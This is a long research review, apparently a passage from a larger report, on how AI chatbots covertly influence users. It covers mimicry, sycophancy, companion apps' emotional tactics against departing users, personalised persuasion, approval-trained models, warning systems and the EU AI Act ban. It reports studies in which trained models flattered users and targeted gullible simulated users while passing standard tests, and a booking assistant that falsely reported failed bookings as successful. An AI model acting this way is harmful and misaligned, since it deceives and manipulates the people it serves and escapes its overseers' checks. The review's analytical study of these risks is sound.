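A computer-generated person avoids this problem, because software can copy someone's movements and keep everything else the same. In 2005, Bailenson and Yee had a virtual speaker deliver a message about campus safety. Listeners rated the speaker as more effective when it repeated their head movements four seconds later. But Wicher and colleagues count seven published papers on imitation by virtual humans, of which three report positive effects, two report mixed effects and two report no effect. In one of the mixed studies, people trusted an imitating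 character more when planning a route but not when investing money.

Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, found that mimicry did not reliably increase rapport or trust. In their first study, 50 people described photographs to two virtual women, one of whom copied their head and torso movements. People felt more rapport with the one who copied them, but their other seven ratings, including trust, did not differ significantly. In a preregistered second study with 40 people, mimicry had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust.

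That study also tested behaviour by having participants walk through a virtual maze in which the characters offered directions. Participants took the advice about 63% of the time when the character had copied them and about 62.5% of the time when it had not. Hale and Hamilton calculated that a sample of 40 would almost certainly detect an effect as large as the one in their first study. But if chance had inflated that first result, they could have missed a smaller effect, and trust did differ slightly in the predicted direction.

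In the first study, 30.5% of participants noticed the copying when the delay was one second, and 3.8% did when it was three seconds. In the second study, 16.6% noticed it with a three-second delay.

Other results vary widely. In *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*, about 650 people rated someone as far more likeable in the mimicry condition (d of about 1.0). In *Experiences of mimicry in eating disorders*, people liked an accomplice less if she had copied them, though none of them noticed the copying. That reversal may be due to chance, since the reported statistic gives a two-sided p value of about 0.07. The details of the copying may also matter, as *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* reports negative social consequences when a person copies with the same hand instead of mirroring.

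The effects credited to imitation may come from responsiveness. Catmur and Heyes (2013) had people lift a hand or foot and then see a hand or foot move on a screen. People enjoyed the task more and were more willing to help the researcher when their movements reliably triggered a movement on the screen, whether or not it was the same one. If responsiveness is enough, every chatbot already has it, and copying the user's style would add little.

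### Copying how someone writes

A text chatbot can imitate a user's formality or use of pronouns, though not their posture. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) ran a preregistered test in which 162 Americans each chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot based on a small OpenAI model. For half of them, software analysed their last five messages before each reply and chose the style for the model to adopt. The other half got a consistently friendly and moderately formal chatbot.

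People found the consistent chatbot more satisfying (d = 0.35) and more personal. They even rated it as better at adapting to them, at 4.14 out of 5 against 3.74. Brandt and Wang suggest that a constantly shifting style makes the chatbot seem incoherent.

That may be so, but the experiment hardly tested mimicry. On average, the adaptive chatbot matched users' language no more closely than the other chatbot did, though the match stayed steadier as the conversation went on. The result is therefore evidence against this way of building a mimic, but little evidence about a chatbot that mirrors people well. Brandt and Wang also didn't ask anyone to make a decision.

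### Being liked and being obeyed

An easier way to become liked is to be around often. In the *mere exposure effect*, people come to prefer things they have met before, such as an unfamiliar shape or name. Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found a correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking, equivalent to a d of about 0.54. Montoya and colleagues reanalysed 81 studies in 2017 and found that liking peaked after roughly 10 to 20 presentations and then declined. Somebody who opens an assistant every day would pass that point within weeks, but an assistant produces new text each time, so liking may not decline as it does for a repeated shape.

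Another way is *ingratiation*, winning favour through compliments, agreement or small services. Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies found that it makes people like the flatterer but doesn't reliably bring rewards. A later meta-analysis of influence at work found that it was modestly linked to being liked and to getting one's way. Flattery tends to fail when its target sees through it, which makes it a better candidate for hidden influence than most techniques in this field.

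*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on charitable giving, separates liking from compliance more directly. It tested eight versions of a fundraising chatbot built with GPT-4o, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The 360 participants, from Britain and the European Union, each talked to one version for three minutes about an invented wildlife charity and then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

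Pessimistic versions of the chatbot made people feel worse, and people trusted them slightly less and thought them less competent. Yet donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions (p = 0.07). If anything, the pessimistic versions raised a little more, but whether a chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic accounted for only about 1% of the variation in giving.

Donations were €0.97 higher for each extra point of trust in the chatbot and €0.92 higher for each extra point of perceived competence. If trust and competence caused the giving, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised about 55 cents less per person, because they scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 lower on competence. They did not, although sadness about the animals may have made up the difference. A simpler explanation is that giving affected the ratings. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding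 what to give, and someone who has just given €8 has a reason to think well of the chatbot that asked for it.

Genç and colleagues present the findings as evidence of a risk of manipulation, which seems too strong for a null result on the main outcome. But the null result doesn't rule out an effect of personality, because each version had only about 45 users, the money was not real, and some of the personalities did not come across. In a separate check, only about a quarter of the people who met an optimistic, submissive chatbot recognised it as submissive. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to one raised donations.

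### When a chatbot takes the user's side

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how it affects people's choices. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. One was how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and another was how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund. Most of the decisions involved real payments.

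For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. They then went straight to the final choice, talked to a baseline chatbot, or talked to a more sycophantic one. Everyone went through each condition three or four times, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves. Some chats used GPT-5.2 and others GPT-4o. The baseline instructions imitated the style of products like ChatGPT, and the sycophantic version added instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes.

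Even with the baseline chatbot, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. If that strengthened people's views, those who began with opposite leanings should have ended up further apart than they did without a chat. The table gives the distance between the two groups' average final choices, in standard deviations.

| | No chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
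|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations supporting the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Distance between final choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The baseline chatbot brought people closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, though 82% of 249 surveyed researchers had predicted the opposite. The likely reason is that the chats included considerations people had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the baseline chatbot than without a chat.

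Extra sycophancy removed nearly all of this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chat did. Whether it did harm therefore depends on whether it is compared with no advice or with the advice the same model could have given. It also raised people's certainty more than the baseline chatbot did and appeared to improve their accuracy less.

People's choices were related most strongly to the balance of arguments and most weakly to flattering language. In the e-book experiment, one-sided caveats also predicted sales better than praise did. People found the chatbot with extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline version, which suggests that flattery is not a dependable way to be liked.

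The baseline chatbot seemed to push people apart in only one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee (p = 0.054). One such result among 30 is about what chance would produce.

This experiment tests a different danger from the one that began this section. The chatbots only encouraged people in a direction they had already chosen, whereas a sponsored chatbot would agree with people to earn their trust and then use that trust to promote a recommendation. Conlon and Schwardmann mention a study of attitudes to self-driving cars that comes closer to this. A chatbot that agreed with people without flattering them gained their trust but hardly changed their attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe an experiment in which a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a quarrel than an AI designed to challenge them did. That outcome is more serious than paying too much for coffee,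 but the experiment measured only stated intentions and had no group without an AI.

### "Before you go"

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, use emotion more openly. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness service, used none.

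They then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a companion app for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
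| Neutral farewell | 16 s | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 s | 3.6 | 43 |
| A pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 s | 1.6 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 s | 1.5 | 60 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 s | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea not to leave | 42 s | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the largest effect was about 80 seconds and three or four short messages. Some of that is almost automatic, because when a companion says it has one more thing to say, people naturally ask what it is.

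The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the more forceful replies made people angry, and some wrote back to object. Others replied out of politeness. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the user had replied at least once, and 75% of those users repeated that they were leaving, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening.

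This influence hardly counts as hidden. People who read the exchanges rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, and some participants in the live experiment complained on Reddit that the companion had been clingy or possessive. The ratings are weak evidence of what users notice for themselves, because the question raised the idea of manipulation. But someone who answers "you can't stop me" has clearly understood that the message is meant to keep them from leaving. The hint about one more thing was the most effective tactic and the least resented. People recognised it as manipulative when asked, but it made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did.

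These experiments show only longer use. De Freitas and colleagues measured time, messages, words and stated intentions, but did not test whether people who stayed would buy a subscription, reveal more about themselves or accept the companion's opinions.

### Minutes and months

Fears about rapport are mostly about relationships that develop over months. In the experiments described here, people talked to a chatbot for 2.5 to 15 minutes, plus any time they chose to add after saying goodbye.

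De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the hint about one more thing works better after a longer acquaintance. In an experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. That suggests the tactic needs no rapport, but a ten-minute difference is little evidence about a companion someone has confided in for months. Guilt, which had no detectable role in the short conversations, could matter much more in a relationship that long.

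There are signs that people become attached to companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues note that users described something like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay. In an earlier study by the same group, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day over a week, but the study was about loneliness and did not test whether the companion could steer them.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, people who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their first leanings after talking to the baseline chatbot than other people did. The movement in that experiment was mostly for the better. If the difference means that regular users take a chatbot's advice more seriously, a chatbot designed to sell something might also sway them more easily. The difference could equally mean that people who are open to advice use AI more.

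To settle the matter, researchers would have to give people either a warm assistant or a plain one for several months, then have both make the same recommendation on something that costs real money. Comparing how many people in each group followed it would show whether the relationship itself had any effect, and asking them why they accepted or refused would show whether they were aware of that effect.

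## Personal tailoring, automated testing and scale

After months of use, an AI assistant may have a record of what its user earns, worries about and believes. The company behind it can also compare how millions of users respond to slightly different replies. Many of the influences described so far are weak or unproven, but AI might strengthen them by fitting each message to its reader, or by testing variations until one works. Even if neither helps, a tiny effect on each of 100 million people could change many decisions.

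### Fitting the message to the person

*Psychological targeting* means choosing a message to suit the recipient's personality. In 2017, Sandra Matz and three colleagues reported field experiments with Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. They inferred each person's extraversion or openness to new experiences from the pages that person had "liked". Advertisements that matched those traits drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones.

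Increases like these start from a very low base. If 1 in 10,000 people who see an advertisement would buy the product anyway, a 50% increase adds one buyer for every 20,000 people. Dean Eckles and other critics pointed out that Facebook's software selects which members of an audience see an advertisement, and favours those likely to respond. People who saw a matching advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw a mismatched one in ways unrelated to the match.

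The idea is best known through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and boasted of targeting voters by personality. The company later said it had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and the political scientist Eitan Hersh dismissed its boasts as "BS". The scandal was about how the firm got the data, and there is no good evidence that its profiles changed votes.

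Language models remove one obstacle to personal tailoring, the cost of writing a separate message for every type of reader. Matz and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024, using ChatGPT. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises their four studies with 1,788 people, in which personalised messages had more influence than generic ones. But some of the outcomes were ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, not measures of whether people changed their minds.

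The same summary describes a 900-person debate experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and two colleagues. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading that person than a human without the information. The comparison changes both the persuader and what the persuader knows, so it cannot show how much the information contributed.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the value of personal tailoring separately in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points.

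Some models received the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it. Others had extra training on conversations that included details such as age, gender and political party, or used a second model to pick the replies most likely to persuade that person. When pooled, these methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point in any experiment. Personalisation therefore had an effect, but it was about a twentieth as large as that of the conversation itself.

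Akbulut and colleagues suggest that different ways of personalising explain some of the conflict with Matz's results. The comparison probably matters too, because a generic message is the same for every reader, while any chatbot responds to what the person has just said. Someone who objects that a policy costs too much will get an answer about cost, whether or not the model knows their age. Ordinary conversation may therefore already supply most of the personal details that are useful for persuasion. In Hackenburg's experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed 200-word message.

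A wrong guess about the reader can also make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the right group raised more than generic appeals in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong group consistently did worse than generic ones. If a wrong guess lowers donations as much as a right guess raises them, tailoring helps only when more than half the guesses are right.

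Several days of tailoring had little effect in another Google DeepMind study. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered previous conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot over the five days, by about the same amount with all three versions. After the first session, people with either personalised version reported taking less of its advice than people with the unpersonalised one (d of about 0.35 and 0.41), though the gap later narrowed. The version with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so its instructions to be personal may have put people off. None of the chatbots had a covert goal, so the study did not test what a sponsor could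 do with the same information.

A headset or watch could give a chatbot information that the user never mentions. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot received these measurements in half of the conversations. Before participants knew it could receive them, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole study, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

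This is a large effect, but the evidence for it is weak. The sample was small, and the chatbot with the data also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It asked fewer questions too, so it may just have sounded more confident. Giving the chatbot the same instructions but someone else's heart rate would show whether the measurements mattered.

### Many facts, some of them wrong

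Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, more than five times the gain from personalisation. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction, including recasting an argument to fit the listener's moral values.

Many of the claims were inaccurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation. Of those claims, 30% would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

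The errors do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The errors may arise because a model that makes so many claims runs short of true ones that support its case. Participants could read every claim and could probably have named some that convinced them, so this influence is largely overt, though they would have found it harder to tell which claims were false.

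Newer results make the advantage of facts less certain. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave more recent models the same instruction to use information. In their first experiment, which had 12,988 participants and covered the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, the instruction made no clear difference overall. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 extra supporters per 100 people to 13, and changed the other three models' effects by less than 2. From this and a second experiment with 6,157 people, they conclude that the instruction makes Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive.

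They also compared the chatbots with a campaign video on immigration. The chatbots gained about 20 supporters per 100 people, and the video gained 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

### Testing until something works

A company that can test thousands of versions of a message doesn't have to understand why one works. To compare two versions, it shows each to a random group of users. Each group needs about 16/d² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the significance threshold in standard errors and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it.

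| True effect (d) | People needed in each group | Extra buyers per 100, if 50 would buy anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 0.4 |

Tests that measure yes-or-no choices need about 50% more people than tests that measure scores, because each answer carries less information. Few psychology laboratories could recruit 6,400 people per group, let alone 160,000. A platform with 100 million users could run the largest of these tests on a third of 1% of its users.

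If a company tests 100 versions of a greeting on 160,000 people each and none has any effect, the best one will still appear to beat the average by about d = 0.006 through luck. This advantage will tend to disappear when the company tests that version again. Similarly, if no list of words about old age slows people down, testing 10,000 lists won't find one that does.

Testing becomes valuable when the versions' true effects differ. If those effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 versions will have an effect of about 0.125, which means 5 extra buyers per 100. Nudges seem to vary much more than that, so a company could gain more by testing them. Testing more versions brings diminishing returns, though. With the same standard deviation, the best of 10,000 would have an effect of only about 0.19.

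Hackenburg and colleagues built a small system of this kind. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then had it choose from at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models. For one model small enough to run on a laptop, the effect rose from about 6 points to 9. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that those models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

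Companies already do this with their own users, although the published example aims to increase use rather than to persuade. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 generations of the model behind its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the launch, Meta tested eight new models, typically giving each to 10% of users for a week. Seven increased use. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them.

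The remaining model failed because the developers had optimized it too heavily for the predictions of software that estimates which reply people will prefer, and training had exploited errors in those predictions. The software rated this model's replies above its predecessor's 71% of the time, yet active users used the new model slightly less. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep that rate below 65%.

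Some of the increase in use may reflect better conversation, since the later models also followed instructions more reliably. But Meta chose training examples partly by whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. This signal would reward the companion apps' guilt trips and hints of something left to say as much as it would reward a good joke. Nie and colleagues do not report that their models learned such tactics.

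### Training on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so the company released it, then began to withdraw it three days later.

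OpenAI says it did not intend the flattery, so this case is not a clear example of a hidden aim. If training produces a tactic because people reward it, the company may have no aim to disclose beyond wanting good ratings.

User ratings of Anthropic's model Claude provide similar evidence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who leave ratings may not be typical, and the software assessed only the potential for harm. Still, training a model to earn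 such ratings could make these conversations more common.

In simulations, this kind of training can teach a model to single out susceptible people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers gave 2% of the users gullible or dependent personalities and had them reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

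Attempts to prevent such behaviour sometimes made it harder to spot. A booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of its training, it learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

A language model played the users in these experiments, and the researchers decided which of them would reward bad advice. The results therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a weakness that is visible in the conversation, but not how many real people have one. The 2% figure is still worrying because behaviour aimed at so few users would hardly change the averages a company monitors.

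### Can a model tell who is susceptible?

Outside a simulation, a chatbot would have to recognise susceptible people from what they type. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In the experiment, 1,648 people answered preliminary questions from a chatbot and then made one of six decisions. The researchers varied how they described the options for three of the decisions, and which option, if any, was the status quo for the other three.

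Some people first answered easy yes-or-no questions, while others had to compare and remember figures. The harder conversation strengthened two of the three framing effects but did not change people's preference for the existing option. If that result holds up, a company might not need to find susceptible people, because a tiring conversation could make ordinary users more susceptible.

The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 to predict each person's choice from their demographic details, with or without the transcript of the preliminary conversation.

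| Decision | Correct without the transcript | Correct with the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Public transport or a car | 47% | 63% |
| An investment | 62% | 76% |
| A safe or a risky plan | 62% | 60% |
| A restaurant | 48% | 48% |
| Dividing a budget | 72% | 72% |
| An academic job | 56% | 53% |

The transcript clearly helped with two decisions and made little difference to the other four. Even where it helped, the model may not have learned much about the individual. When Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies with random text, accuracy barely changed, so the model was probably relying on the chatbot's side of the conversation. GPT-5, a newer model, predicted people's choices less accurately than the GPT-4 models did.

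Predicting a choice is also easier than predicting susceptibility. A susceptible person is someone who would have chosen differently if the chatbot had described the options differently, but each participant saw only one description. The model could predict many choices correctly based only on which option most people prefer.

Targeting has to be fairly accurate to be worth using. Imagine a tactic that makes half of a company's users 5 percentage points more likely to buy something and the other half 3 points less likely. Using it on everyone would raise sales by 1 point. A system that always picked the right half would raise them by 2.5 points, but one that was right only 60% of the time would raise them by 0.9 points, which is less than using the tactic on everyone. A platform that can see what each user bought after thousands of earlier messages would have much more information than GPT-4.1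 had here, and we can't tell from these results how well it would do.

### A million changed choices

If an assistant with 100 million users moves a decision by one percentage point, it changes a million choices. When people would otherwise split evenly, that takes an effect size of only about d = 0.025. But a one-point shift in an experiment would not necessarily produce a million lasting changes, so the table subtracts some likely losses.

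| Adjustment | Net choices changed |
|---|---|
| Everyone moves one point in the intended direction | 1,000,000 |
| 30 million of the users move one point the other way instead | 400,000 |
| 40% of the shift remains after a month | 160,000 |
| Competing influences cancel half of what remains | 80,000 |

All the figures except the 40% are invented. The 40% comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. As with defaults, it matters little that the effect fades when people decide immediately.

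Effects in opposite directions reduce the net total without reducing the number of people affected. In the second row, the assistant leads 700,000 people to do what the company wanted and 300,000 to do the reverse, so it still changes a million people's choices.

Thousands of advertisers pull people in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. An instruction in a single popular assistant pushes all of its users the same way, and people who get most of their information from that assistant will encounter fewer competing influences.

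The table's final figure of 80,000 also depends on every user having the conversation. Hackenburg's participants were paid to discuss politics, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to do so at such length. If only one user in 20 did, the figure would fall to 4,000.

Even 4,000 votes can decide a close local election, although the assistant would have changed the choice of only one user in 25,000. Probably nobody outside the company would notice. An independent researcher would need about 40,000 people in each group, or access to the company's records, to have an 80% chance of detecting even the original one-point shift.

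## Whether warnings, labels and legal bans reach the channels that work

If outsiders can hardly detect a small shift in the choices of millions of people, it makes sense to warn those people directly. Warnings and labels assume that an influence works only because people are unaware of it. Experiments can test this by telling people about the influence and checking whether the effect disappears, as it should if it depends on their ignorance.

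The prediction that noticing an influence weakens it fits the influences with the weakest replication records. Bargh argued that people stop responding to words about old age once they notice the theme, and a 2010 review made a similar claim about imitation. The influences that replicate seem to depend much less on secrecy.

### Telling people about a default

In 2015, the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors which treatments someone would want if they were too ill to say. The form had a preselected option. The researchers told some people about the default beforehand and others afterwards, then let them change their answers. The default still influenced their choices.

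In a 2018 laboratory experiment, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues used a preset amount, or default, to encourage people to contribute to cutting carbon emissions. They told some people that the default might influence them, others what its purpose was, and others both. The default raised contributions, and none of the disclosures significantly changed its effect. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues write in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (2023) that a nudge can remain effective after people become aware of it.

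This is not very surprising, because people who keep a default to save effort, or because it looks like advice, can do so just as easily once they know about it. But the aims disclosed in both experiments were fairly benign. Participants were not told that the designer would earn a commission, which might matter more to anyone who had taken the default for honest advice.

The experiments on AI persuasion disclosed less welcome facts, but this gave people little protection either. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce sales of the promoted e-books, and warnings that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in users' opinions.

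Training people to spot a tactic can fall short in the same way. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 7,286 participants, in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation. They got better at identifying it, but they got better at telling true claims from false ones only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

### A dog that barks at the chatbot

The experiment in *AI Watchdog*, run mainly by researchers at the MIT Media Lab, compared warnings given in advance with warnings given during a conversation. Its 150 American participants, 30 in each of five groups, used a chatbot based on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation on social media.

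Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages followed hidden instructions to manipulate. The chatbot might compliment the user's taste, favour one brand, claim to remember the smell of bread, slip in a topic nobody had raised, or encourage something unwise, such as putting clients' names in the presentation. A decision followed each of these messages. In one message, the chatbot described a hotel warmly and gave a cheaper, better-rated rival a single plain sentence.

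An animated dog helped four of the groups, while the control group had no help. Two of the four got a briefing on the five tactics before they started, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. For the other two, a separate AI model checked each message as it arrived. When it detected a tactic, the dog barked, named the tactic and asked a question about the exchange. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply before continuing. Everyone, including the control group, could flag messages they thought were manipulative.

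| Help | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning at the moment, dismissable | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning at the moment, reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced how often people followed the steered suggestions, by 18 percentage points, though the data are compatible with anything from about 8 to 28. In the hotel decision, 13% of the group given this warning chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of the control group.

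The briefings lowered the figure by about 12 points. The remaining gap between them and the dismissable warning could easily be due to chance, as could the gap between the two kinds of live warning. With 30 people per group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about d = 0.7 or larger. It therefore does not show that a well-timed warning works better than a briefing, or that making people stop and think backfires.

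If the compulsory reply did weaken the warning, people may simply have found replying tiresome. The warning went off about 13 times per person, and roughly three in ten of those alarms came at messages with no planned manipulation. Forcing people to pause has reduced their over-reliance on AI in some one-off decisions, but it failed to do so in an earlier experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

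The warnings did not measurably improve recognition of manipulation. Four in five participants flagged no manipulative messages, and the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant. Afterwards, all five groups rated the amount of manipulation similarly. The group with the dismissable warning gave the lowest average rating, 3.1 out of 7, although a barking dog had warned them about manipulation throughout.

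The researchers suggest that people may recognise manipulation without resisting it. Other evidence supports this. In Werner's experiment, for example, shoppers who correctly named the favoured novel were still steered towards it. But flagging is a poor measure of recognition when a dog has just named the tactic, because people who have seen that have little reason to flag the same message, and even less if they have also typed a reply about it.

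It is also unclear how much of the resistance was good judgement. The main measure counts only steered suggestions, so a person who had come to distrust everything the chatbot said would score well. The hotel result is more reassuring because the warned group moved towards a cheaper, better-rated hotel, although nobody had to pay for the room or stay in it. The researchers describe such a monitor as a second layer of persuasion, which a company with other motives could use to steer people.

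The results for individual tactics don't show which tactic is stronger, because the tasks differed. After a compliment, people could accept or decline one suggestion, and they accepted 77% of these suggestions. In the brand decisions, they chose between two named options and picked the favoured brand only 29% of the time. Nobody received the same suggestion without the compliment, so the effect of the flattery itself is unknown.

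One likely reason the dog helped with the hotels, when labels did so little for the e-books, is that participants could click through to each hotel's real ratings, whereas Salvi and colleagues had asked e-book shoppers not to look anything up. A warning gives people a reason to check, which is useful only if they can. Similarly, in five earlier studies cited in *AI Watchdog*, with 731 participants, explanations of an AI's advice reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone.

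### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright instead of relying on people to resist it. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide to the bans. Two days later, the Commission published its interpretation, which does not bind the courts, in the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The ban applies only when four conditions hold together:

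- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They therefore decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
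- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the Commission says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly.

The European Commission reads the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques as also covering a system that learns them from its training data or from human feedback, regardless of what the company intended. That could include flattery that a model learns because users reward it. Incidental manipulation is not covered if the company has taken suitable precautions.

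The harm condition excludes far more. It covers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must be significant. An assistant that steered a million people to a slightly worse e-book would probably fall outside the ban, even though the total effect was large.

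According to the Commission's examples, the ban could cover a chatbot that sells fraudulent products and causes serious losses, or a companion chatbot that makes users so emotionally dependent that some become suicidal. It would not cover a companion that is merely more engaging because it seems human. It also would not cover a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because their discomfort is temporary and the benefit outweighs it.

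### The argument over "subliminal"

The Act does not define "subliminal". In one early hypothetical example from the Commission, an inaudible sound in a lorry cab keeps the driver on the road for longer than is safe. That sound would be subliminal in psychologists' strict sense.

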